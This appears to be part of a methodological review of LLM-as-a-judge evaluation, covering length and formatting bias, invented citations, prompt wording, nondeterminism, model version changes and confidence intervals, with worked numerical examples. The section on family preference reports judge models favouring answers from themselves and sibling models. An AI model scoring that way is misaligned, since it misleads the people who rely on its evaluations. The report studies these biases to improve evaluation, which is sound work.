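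The cleanest test for a systematic error is to change one feature of an answer while keeping its substance the same. A researcher could take several answers about tenancy law, turn their paragraphs into bullet points and have the judge score both versions of each. If the bulleted versions consistently score higher, the layout is raising the scores. Keeping the substance the same is hard, because a language model that rewrites an answer at twice the length may add a new argument or drop an exception.

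Another test leaves the answers alone and compares the judge's scores with those of experts. A correlation between length and score isn't enough to show bias, because longer answers often cover more issues and deserve higher scores. In this invented example, the longer answers really are better:

| Words in the answer | Expert's score | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
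| 300 | 60 | 65 | 63 |
| 400 | 70 | 75 | 76 |
| 500 | 80 | 85 | 89 |

Length and score have a correlation of exactly 1 for both judges. But the first judge has no length bias, since it scores every answer 5 points too high. The second adds 3 undeserved points for every 100 words beyond the first 200. To separate the two errors, one can fit a line to the gaps between judge and expert:

judge's score − expert's score = a + b × extra length

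Here *a* is general leniency and *b* is the length bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, applies the same idea to pairwise comparisons. It measures how much more often a judge prefers the longer answer than people do. This assumes that the people are right, so it misses any length bias that they share with the judge.

### Length and formatting

Judges may favour long, neatly formatted answers because developers train language models partly on human ratings, and people tend to like answers that look thorough. A longer answer also has more chances to match something in the reference.

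The size and direction of the length bias depend on the judge. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers. On a measure where 0 means no preference, a Llama model and two Gemini models favoured the longer version by 0.24 to 0.44, GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter version (−0.12). All five also took completeness into account, choosing the complete version 88% to 100% of the time when the shorter one was incomplete. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of the four judges it tested, but not in Skywork.

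A judge that is neutral on average can still react to length. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a Microsoft and Yonsei University study in which changing the length of answers reversed GPT-4o's choice in 36.6% of tests. This is compatible with Soumik's result if the reversals go in both directions. Some reversals probably reflect ordinary inconsistency, since judges often reverse close decisions for no good reason.

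Formatting seems to matter more than length. In Soumik's experiments, the preference for one style over another ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) over plain prose. The preference based on an answer's position in the prompt was at most 0.04. In the Microsoft and Yonsei study, rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed GPT-4o's choice in 39.4% of cases. Fine-tuning can easily change a model's formatting, for example if the training answers are all in plain paragraphs.

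GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, so these figures may not hold for the strongest current judges. They are more relevant to the fine-tuning study, whose judge is about as old as these two models.

One remedy is to correct for length after judging. AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, fits a statistical model of the judge's choices that includes the difference in length between two answers, then uses it to predict how often each system would win if the lengths were equal. Its developers reported in 2024 that this raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

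Without expert scores, such a correction can go badly wrong. In the invented example, the first judge's scores rise by 10 points per 100 words. If someone attributed the whole increase to length bias and subtracted it, all four answers would get a 55, although the expert's scores range from 50 to 80. With even a small human-graded sample, one could estimate b from the gaps between the judge's and expert's scores and subtract only the undeserved points.

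The other common remedy is to change the judge's prompt or procedure. Soumik compared nine debiasing strategies. The best one for Claude Sonnet 4 raised its agreement by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points. The gains for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were small enough to be due to chance. No combination of judge and strategy exceeded 71.0% agreement.

### Claims and citations that a judge can't check

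A judge that sees only the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer can't look up the authorities the candidate cites. An invented precedent with a plausible name and year looks much like a real one. A precedent's absence from the reference answer proves little, because a good answer may cite other authorities. GPT-4o overlooked invented provisions when it judged answers to the Polish exam.

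Confidence is hard to test separately from substance. "The tenant can probably withhold rent" and "the tenant can withhold rent" differ in both tone and legal advice, and a lawyer might rightly prefer the more cautious version.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, tested nine models on four sets of factual questions for authority bias and three other biases. Authority bias is the tendency to accept a claim because an expert or respected source supposedly supports it. The researchers consider prompts that warn the judge about bias brittle, and instead have a second model inspect the first one's reasoning before giving the final verdict. GPT-4o was the best auditor for authority bias, but models that resisted biases well weren't necessarily good at catching them in others. Kimi-K2.5, for example, was among the most resistant models but audited Qwen2.5-72B poorly. The method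 needs written reasoning, so it can't be used on the judge in the fine-tuning study, which returns only a number.

No published study seems to have measured how many points an invented citation adds to a long legal answer. Testing this would take little effort: add one invented precedent to each of 100 answers, score them again and compare the scores. The equivalent test in security would use an invented vulnerability identifier. In both fields, the most dependable remedy is probably to have ordinary software look up every citation in a database before the judge scores the answer.

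### Severity and the layout of the prompt

Judges differ in which scores they give most often. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five judges score chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Without a reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers the top score, while Mistral Small gave more 4s than human graders did. Training can change how a judge scores. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models trained to have different characters gave different scores to identical stories. If a judge is too harsh or too lenient, adding or subtracting a constant estimated from a human-graded sample corrects its scores only if the error is the same for every answer, which it wasn't in the Polish exam.

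Judges can drift towards the reference answer's score if the prompt gives it one. When Li, Dou and colleagues labelled the reference as a 1, 2, 3 or 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the candidate answer a similar score. Labelling the reference as a 5 didn't have this effect. It changed 35% to 49% of the scores that the judges gave without a reference, but it also brought agreement with human graders to or near its best level. A large change in scores therefore doesn't show bias unless we know which scores were better. The fine-tuning study presents its reference as a good answer without giving it a number, which is probably close to the safe case of labelling it as a 5.

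When a prompt describes each score, the order of the descriptions can affect the judge's scores. Li, Dou and colleagues found that listing them from 5 down to 1, instead of from 1 up to 5, changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark and 46.2% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584, so the usual ascending order is not necessarily the most accurate.

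*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by rotating the score descriptions so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge that ignored the order would then choose each of the five positions 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral.

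Telling the judges to ignore the order reduced the effect by only 1%. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced it by about a third. Averaging scores over several random orders also improved the strongly biased judges' agreement with people. Three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten did, while repeating the same order ten times helped little.

Xu and colleagues found a similar problem when a judge scores several criteria in one reply. A criterion's average score changed with its place in the list, by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. The judge in AutoSec-RAN returns four scores in a fixed order, so it may have this bias. The prompts in the fine-tuning study don't describe individual scores or ask for separate ones, so at most the order of the criteria might affect their weight, for example by making legal correctness count more because it comes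 first.

### When one good quality lifts the others

The halo effect occurs when one good quality improves a grader's opinion of unrelated ones. A judge might, for example, score a well-organised answer too highly for legal correctness. To test this, one could make an answer's organisation worse without changing its legal content and see whether its score for legal correctness drops. The order effect that Xu and colleagues found may be partly a halo effect, since a judge that writes several scores in a row has the earlier scores in its context when it produces the later ones, but they didn't test this explanation.

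The Polish exam shows how hard it is to identify a halo from scores alone. The committee and GPT-4o both gave GPT-4.1's judgment good marks for construction, but only GPT-4o also gave it good marks for the law. GPT-4o may have done so because the construction was good, because it is lenient in general, or because it missed the legal mistake. A single overall score, as in the fine-tuning study, makes a halo even harder to identify.

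Scoring each criterion in a separate call would prevent one score from influencing another, but it may reduce accuracy overall. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared five ways of scoring open-ended answers without a reference. Breaking the criteria into smaller parts consistently did worse than simpler approaches. A single rubric did best, lowering the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with the baseline judges. The tests covered essays, biology and attempts to obtain harmful answers, so the methods might rank differently in law.

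### Preference for the judge's own family

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models rated their own texts above texts by other models and by people, and linked this to the models' ability to recognise their own writing. But Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the Surface* that a model that gives its own answers higher scores may simply have written better answers. More recent studies therefore try to hold answer quality constant.

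Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, looked for family preference, in which a judge favours models from the same developer. They used four families of open-weight models from 2024. Judges from each family compared answers by all four families to 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge assessed its own text. The table shows how often each family won, with a tie or a reversed verdict counting as half a win:

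| Candidate family | Wins with its own family's judge | Wins with the other judges | Family preference | Naive measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54% | 51% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Qwen | 62% | 54% | 8 points | 16 points |
| Gemma | 54% | 46% | 8 points | 6 points |
| Yi | 50% | 42% | 8 points | 0 points |

Awuni and colleagues measure a judge's bias toward its own model family by comparing how often that family's answers win with that judge and with the other judges. Yi's answers won 50% of the time with the Yi judge and 42% with the others, which makes the Yi judge about as biased as Qwen's. A simpler measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. It makes the Qwen judge look extremely biased and the Yi judge perfectly fair because it ignores differences in answer quality. The panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers strongest and Yi's weakest.

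The effect didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues accounted for human preferences. This supports the finding but isn't conclusive, because their two human annotators agreed on only 66.5% of the comparisons.

Judges likely favour answers from their own model family because the text is familiar. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge and found that words written by a model from the judge's own family were, on average, about twice as probable as words from other models. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. This suggests that judges favour text resembling what they would have written, although predictability may not be the cause.

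Newer models show a similar preference. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes an analysis that the Chatbot Arena team published in September 2026. Twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from that year that users had already voted on. Most judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models. The judges also agreed with each other far more often than with the users. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the user had chosen it only 60.6% of the time. However, each comparison had only one vote, and a casual user may prefer the worse answer, so not every disagreement is an error by the judges. Han and Kim's own experiment also found that judges favour some providers.

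Hiding the author's name from a judge does little to reduce its preference for its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. This preference fell slightly, by about 8%, when the prompt revealed who wrote each answer. Removing the rubric didn't weaken it either. The fine-tuning study's anonymous prompts are sensible, but a judge can apparently respond to a familiar style without knowing who wrote the answer.

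Choosing a more capable judge doesn't reliably reduce self-preference either. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Some benchmarks, including *GPBam*, adjust their scores for self-preference instead.

Fine-tuning can also lead a judge to favour a model unrelated to it. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favoured models trained on data generated by a model related to the judge, and it describes this bias as harder to detect than those identified earlier. The bias could affect the security scores in the fine-tuning study, because the origin of the security dataset's answers is unclear. If a Qwen model wrote them, the Qwen judge might favour whichever training method best reproduces their style.

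Familiarity may also explain why a judge could give undeserved points to answers that resemble the reference. Once the judge has read the reference, its phrases become more predictable, so an answer that repeats them may score higher than an equally correct paraphrase. None of these studies tests this directly, but a researcher could do so by rewording good answers, having a lawyer confirm that the legal content is unchanged, and checking whether the scores fall.

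### From pairwise comparison to single scores

Most of the figures for length, formatting and family preference come from pairwise comparisons, which Dev and colleagues also describe as the well-studied case. They may not carry over to pointwise scoring, because a tiny bias can decide the winner of a close comparison. Suppose a judge adds 2 points out of 100 for bullet points. Adding bullet points to one of two equally good answers would make it win every time, but would raise its score by only 2 points. That could still matter if the systems being compared are only a few points apart.

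A reference answer gives a judge something concrete to check an answer against, so length and formatting may affect its scores less. It is unknown how much this helps with long legal and cybersecurity answers.

There is more evidence for family preference in pointwise scoring. Awuni and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found it in pointwise or rubric-based evaluation. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that can also process images, found family preference in nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models. It also found that providing a reference changed the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro's self-preference in most cases. In Garg's study, however, models that scored stories favoured their own family only slightly.

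### Panels of judges

Pooling several judges, another common remedy, helps less when they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on short questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, 100 people had given an answer. On the main dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

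effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a correlation of r = 0.391, k = 9 judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). An unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to about 2.6, or 1 / 0.391.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. On a second dataset, the panel did worse than its best member (77.7% against 84.2%). All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions on the main dataset, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, unanimous answers would almost never be wrong. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

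Kohli's exact accuracy figures won't apply to legal essays, because his questions were short classification tasks and the figures depend on what most annotators answered. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, report better results for panels that scored summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. They trained a separate model to predict which judges would be reliable on each text and gave those judges more weight. The weighted panel's scores agreed with people's scores better than those of single judges or fixed panels did. Accuracy peaked at around five to eight judges and declined slightly with more. But the method needs human scores for training, and anyone who has those can also measure each judge's bias directly.

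A panel should help most with biases that its members don't share. If one of four judges scores answers from its own model family 8 points too high and the other three are neutral, the panel's average for those answers is only 2 points too high. If all four add 8 points for markdown formatting, the average for answers that use it is still 8 points too high.

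## Score changes when the answer stays the same

A judge may score a legal answer 74 on Monday and 79 on Tuesday, although nobody has touched its legal content. This can happen for four reasons:

- The judge returns a different score for exactly the same input.
- Someone has reworded the judge's prompt without changing what it asks for.
- The answer's layout has changed, for example through extra blank lines.
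- The provider has replaced the model but kept its name.

Each of these needs its own test, because fixing one often does nothing for the others.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

The same input often gets different scores even at a temperature of 0, which rules out random draws, because the model's probabilities shift slightly between calls. These shifts arise because computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6.

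Rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a server also processes requests from many users in batches, and the result for one request can depend on which others share its batch. Willison (2025) quotes an article by Thinking Machines Lab that attributes most of the variation to the server's constantly changing load. The company also published code that makes the results independent of the batch.

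The shifts in token probability are tiny. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested four small models on competition mathematics with different batch sizes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the probability of the most likely token had a standard deviation of about 0.003 to 0.006. A shift that small changes the model's choice only if two tokens are almost tied, which can easily happen when a judge gives a score. If 7 and 8 are about equally likely as the first digit, rounding can turn a 78 into an 82. There are many more near-ties when a judge reasons before scoring, and one changed word early on can alter everything after it.

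### How much scores vary between runs

When the temperature is above 0, it changes scores far more than rounding does. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of an answer's five scores averaged 0.07 at a temperature of 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. Ranked by average score, the answers were in much the same order at all three temperatures. Some models can't be set to 0, such as the GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), which required a temperature of at least 1. When GPT-5-mini graded 23 students' programming assignments five times, one student's total varied by 6.5 points.

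*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) collected 50 scores per answer from each of two small OpenAI models at a temperature of 1. Scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a scale of 1 to 10. This noise made up 44.7% of the total variance, but nearly all the answers were good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 for the two sets, so there was little real variation to compare the noise with.

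Scores are much steadier when the judge applies a detailed marking scheme. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 mathematics exams four times on 28 criteria. The intraclass correlation between single runs was 0.991. The least stable criteria belonged to an open-ended geometry proof, which is more like a long legal answer than an equation or numerical result is. On two of these criteria, all four runs agreed for 88.3% and 91.5% of the exams, compared with 96% to 100% for most criteria about equations and numerical results.

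A judge's scores can also be highly reliable overall even if they often change slightly between runs. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), a GPT model had an intraclass correlation of 0.935 over three runs, but the scores from two runs matched exactly only 36% of the time. The average difference was 0.24 points on a scale of 0 to 4.

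The closest evidence on long expert answers comes from medicine. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had GPT-4.1 grade a full set of answers from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, twice on different days at a temperature of 0. Some individual comparisons switched between win, tie and loss, but the ranking of 13 types of medical error stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.81). In law, the *GradeLegal* study found that GPT-5's agreement with human graders barely changed over three runs. No published study seems to have repeatedly scored long legal or security answers from 1 to 100.

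### Rewording the prompt

A judge that is stable from run to run can still react to harmless changes in its instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured both kinds of instability for 25 judges. In one task, the judges rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5. Each judge received the same prompt twice and also a reworded version. The table shows how often five of them repeated their rating:

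| Judge | Same prompt again | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.2% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 70.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.6% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% |

DeepSeek loses only 5.4 points in this comparison, but its scores already differ so often on identical prompts that rewording has less agreement to reduce. The small loss therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek is robust. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusions from judges that give the same score on identical prompts less than 90% of the time.

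Among the remaining judges, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points on coherence, but by only 5.7 points when they judged whether a statement was true. Much of the difference comes from the five-point scale used for coherence. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low, the drop on coherence shrank to 7.4 points. Most ratings that changed moved by a single point.

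The software around the judge also affects how consistently it scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its coherence rating 99.8% of the time when called directly, but 68.4% of the time inside an agent program that sent it fifty items at once.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, a close relative of the fine-tuning study's judge that can also process images. The researchers wrote five versions of each judge prompt, and people confirmed that the versions described much the same task. When this model rated answers from 1 to 5 against a reference, its kappa across the five versions was only 0.20, compared with 0.85 for GPT-OSS-120B. These kappas are unweighted, which exaggerates small changes because a one-point difference counts as much as a four-point one. Five runs with unchanged prompts had an average kappa of 0.89 across all the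 judges, and human annotators who worked from the reworded instructions reached about 0.80.

Rewording the judge's prompt can also change how systems rank. On short factual questions, the ranking of four systems changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompt versions, but on one set of dialogues it never changed. Some of the systems may have been nearly tied, since each task had only 100 questions. Still, Vennemeyer and colleagues used only one prompt for law and one for security, so readers can't tell whether equally good wordings would have produced the same ranking.

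Subasic and colleagues tested five prompt wordings and found that none worked best everywhere. Averaging the scores from all five helped more than choosing one. On three datasets, the correlation with human scores was between 0.42 and 0.49 with the original prompt and rose to 0.54 or 0.55 with averaging.

### Changing the layout: RAND's test harness

In February 2026, the American research organisation RAND released a free tool for this kind of test, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). A language model alters a sample of answers, a second model checks the alterations, and a person can correct or reject them. The judge then scores the altered answers, and the tool reports how often the judge's scores match the scores those answers should get.

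They tried the harness on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. PERSUADE contains student essays scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench tests whether models produce harmful content, and FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety. These are the average results for the four judges:

| Change to the answer | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
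| None (exact copies) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Spacing or indentation (three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer, same content | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter, same content | 47.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev, Sloan and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disturb judges more than changes in wording do. The first row weakens that conclusion because the judges missed the expected score for most of the exact copies of the essays. Their low results after a change in spacing are therefore weak evidence about the effect of spacing. On HarmBench, the layout changes did lower results by 6 to 18 points compared with exact copies. On FORTRESS, they lowered results by at most 11 points, while paraphrasing lowered them by 26.

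The harness also does not separate accuracy from repeatability. A judge that gives ten copies of an essay the same wrong score is perfectly consistent but fails the test with exact copies. A better test would compare the judge's scores for the original and altered answers, then subtract the disagreement between identical runs, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did for prompts.

The most worrying result is in the last row, where the judges gave the right verdict on only half of the FORTRESS answers that a model had rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict. Some of the rewrites may have been poor, although a reviewer accepted them without edits. Most tests used only ten answers, so one answer could move a judge's result by ten points.

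A fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, used records of AI agents at work, with rule violations added or removed. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as a judge on this benchmark because Sonnet's scores often contradicted its own reasoning. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick were right 90.6% of the time, and Opus and Gemini were right 81.3% of the time. Opus missed 31% of the added violations, while Gemini flagged 25% of the records whose violations had been removed. No judge did best on every benchmark, and Llama, the cheapest, was often among the best.

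### A new model behind an old name

Many providers let users request a model by a general name, such as "GPT-4o", and later switch that name to a newer version. A benchmark that uses the general name may then get a new judge without anyone noticing.

Even a minor update to the judge model can change its scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 and kept the prompts the same. Of the research proposals that version 3.1 had ranked in the top 30%, 59% fell out of that group, and version 3.2 gave a single score to 93% of all proposals. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), versions of Claude Opus reviewed the same scientific papers. With one prompt, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Changing the prompt or the surrounding software moved a single version's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap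 between the two versions was always at least 43 points.

Upgrading the judge model can shift its scores and lower its agreement with human graders. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay scoring, and all five made the judge noticeably harsher or more lenient. Agreement with human graders, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), rose slightly from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 but fell by roughly 0.1 from 4.5 to 4.6.

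Requesting a dated version of a model should prevent such changes, but one paper reports a case where it didn't. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. An effect that was strong in May was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper attributes this to a silent update, but a fault in the experiment could also produce such a result.

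Downloading an open-weight model solves this problem because the file on disk doesn't change. The fine-tuning study's judge is open-weight, so anyone can still obtain it and, with the same software and settings, repeat the scoring years from now. But keeping the model fixed doesn't make it less sensitive to the wording of its prompt. Llama-3.3-70B is also open-weight, and rewording the prompt changed more than a fifth of its coherence ratings.

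### What averaging can fix

A simple model separates these influences:

score = answer effect + run effect + prompt effect + remainder

The answer effect is the average score the judge would give this answer over many runs and reasonable prompts. The run effect changes with each run, even when the input is identical. The prompt effect comes from the wording of a particular prompt and stays the same across runs. The remainder covers everything else, such as a wording that raises the scores of some answers and lowers others.

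Suppose the answer effects have a standard deviation of 15 points and the run effects one of 6, and everyone uses the same prompt. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from the answers:

reliability of one run = 15² / (15² + 6²) = 225 / (225 + 36) = 0.86

Averaging three runs divides the variance of the noise by three:

reliability of three runs = 225 / (225 + 12) = 0.95

Yagubyan measured noise with a standard deviation of roughly 6 points out of 100 at a temperature of 1. This noise matters much less for a system's average score. Over 200 questions, independent noise of this size moves the average by only about 6 / √200, or 0.4 points.

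These reliabilities describe how well the judge separates any two answers in the set, but separating two answers to the same question is harder. In Landesberg's chatbot data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores came from differences between questions, since some questions got better answers from every system. If the same split applied here, only 26% of the variance of 225, or 58.5, would come from differences between answers to the same question. The reliability of one run would then be 58.5 / (58.5 + 36), or 0.62.

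Rewording changes the calculation again. Suppose each wording also shifts individual answers up or down with a standard deviation of 8, which adds a variance of 64:

| How the judge is used | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | 225 / (225 + 64 + 36) | 0.69 |
| One prompt, three runs | 225 / (225 + 64 + 12) | 0.75 |
| Three prompts, one run each | 225 / (225 + 21.3 + 12) | 0.87 |

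Running a judge three times with different prompt wordings costs about as much as running it three times with one wording, and it improves reliability much more. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) reports a similar result with simulated scores for short written requests. Five runs of one prompt and model raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

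Averaging over runs, like averaging over questions or judges, doesn't remove an error they all share. Suppose an answer deserves a 60, but the judge scores answers like it 12 points too high. Three runs might return 66, 78 and 72, which average 72. A hundred runs would also average about 72, and the small spread around that figure would make it look trustworthy. Averaging also doesn't correct errors caused by a prompt that leaves out an important criterion or contains the wrong reference answer. In the exam study with four runs, averaging them reduced the error against human grades only from about 1.9 or 2.0 points to 1.87.

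The usual reliability checks do not reveal such errors either. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated judges, and the calculation counted it as part of the answer effect, which made the scores look more reliable. Only a comparison with human scores revealed this preference. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge scored 20 answers identically in both runs, so its reliability was 1.000 regardless of the quality of the scores.

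A judge can score consistently and still be wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked physics answers at three sampling temperatures. Its average error was about 0.11 at all three when the prompt included the correct solution, and about 0.36 at all three when the prompt included a false one.

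## Confidence intervals over the evaluation set

Vennemeyer and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval with each average score. The usual formula for such an interval mainly accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions, so the interval can be very narrow even when the judge is consistently wrong.

### Where the interval comes from

Suppose a judge has scored a system's answers to n questions, and the scores have a standard deviation of s. If the questions are an independent random sample from a much larger pool, the variance of the average is the variance of a single score divided by n. The square root of that is the standard error:

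standard error = s / √n

According to the central limit theorem, averages over many questions roughly follow a normal distribution, even if single scores don't. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, which leads to the usual formula:

95% interval = average score ± 1.96 × s / √n

With 200 questions, an average score of 70 and a standard deviation of 18, the standard error is 18 / √200 = 1.27 and the 95% confidence interval is 70 ± 2.5.

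*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the pool from which evaluation questions are drawn as an unseen "super-population". If someone repeatedly drew 200 new questions from it and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the judge's average over the whole pool. The interval therefore describes how much the judge's average would vary across other sets of questions of the same kind. An interval calculated from tenancy questions doesn't show how the judge would perform on tax law. The pool is also usually hypothetical, since few people build a dataset by random sampling.

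For right-or-wrong verdicts, the standard error simplifies to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of answers the judge accepts. Miller points out that the technical report for Meta's Llama 3 also used this formula for scores that can fall between right and wrong, which makes the intervals too wide. In the example with an average score of 70 out of 100, the formula would give ±6.4 instead of ±2.5.

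### What it leaves out

Judge bias is the most serious error that the interval leaves out. If the judge scores every answer 12 points too high, the average rises by 12 points and the interval's width doesn't change. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge whose right-or-wrong verdicts match the experts' 90% of the time can still overestimate or underestimate a system's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

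The confidence interval accounts for only some of the noise between scoring runs. Noise that is independent across answers spreads the scores out, so s already includes it, even if the judge scored each answer only once. But a single run isn't enough to tell how much of the spread is noise, and the interval doesn't account for anything that shifts a whole run, such as a change in the judge's software.

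The formula also treats the judge and its prompt as fixed, so the interval doesn't include the variation from changing either. In the AutoSec-RAN study, the average scores that three judges gave the same 313 answers differed by up to 0.063. If the individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.18, the interval around each average would be only about ±0.02.

In a study of training methods, training also adds random variation to the scores. A different random seed, which can change the order of the training examples, would produce a slightly different model. Suppose the average scores of models trained by the same method have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the study trains one model per method, this adds 2² + 2² = 8 to the variance of the gap between two methods. Even with an unlimited number of questions, the gap's 95% interval would be ±5.5 points, and only more training runs could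 narrow it further.

Confidence intervals can cover different sources of randomness, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends that every report state which ones its intervals cover.

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle a comparison

Vennemeyer and colleagues mention overlapping confidence intervals when they argue that the six methods leave models about equally vulnerable at small training budgets. Overlap is weak evidence that two systems are equal, though many readers also rely on it.

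Suppose one system averages 70 and another 73 on the same 200 questions, both with a standard deviation of 18. Their intervals run from 67.5 to 72.5 and from 70.5 to 75.5, so they overlap. To test the gap itself, one needs its own standard error. If the two systems had answered different questions, their variances would simply add up:

unpaired standard error = √((18² + 18²) / 200) = 1.80

The gap would then be 3 ± 3.5 points, which includes zero.

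But the systems answered the same questions, and a hard question tends to lower both scores. Imagine that one system scores 40, 62, 75 and 91 on four questions and the other scores 44, 64, 79 and 93. The scores of each system vary enormously, but the second system is ahead by 2 or 4 points every time. The paired difference is the gap between the two scores on one question, and its variance is smaller the more closely the scores rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.7 between the systems' scores:

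paired standard error = √((18² + 18² − 2 × 0.7 × 18 × 18) / 200) = 0.99

The gap is now 3 ± 1.9 points, which clearly excludes zero. The three methods set very different hurdles for the same data:

| Method | Smallest gap that counts as a difference |
|---|---|
| Check that the two separate intervals don't overlap | 5.0 points |
| Calculate an unpaired interval for the gap | 3.5 points |
| Calculate a paired interval for the gap | 1.9 points |

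A correlation of 0.7 is plausible. In Landesberg's chatbot data, about three quarters of the variance in the judge's scores came from differences between questions, and six versions of one base model probably do badly on many of the same questions.

Miller recommends publishing the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the systems' scores. In his invented example, a model called Dreadnought beats another called Galleon on two of three tests, but the paired confidence intervals for both wins include zero. Galleon's one win, by 2.5 points in mathematics, has an interval from 1.2 to 3.8.

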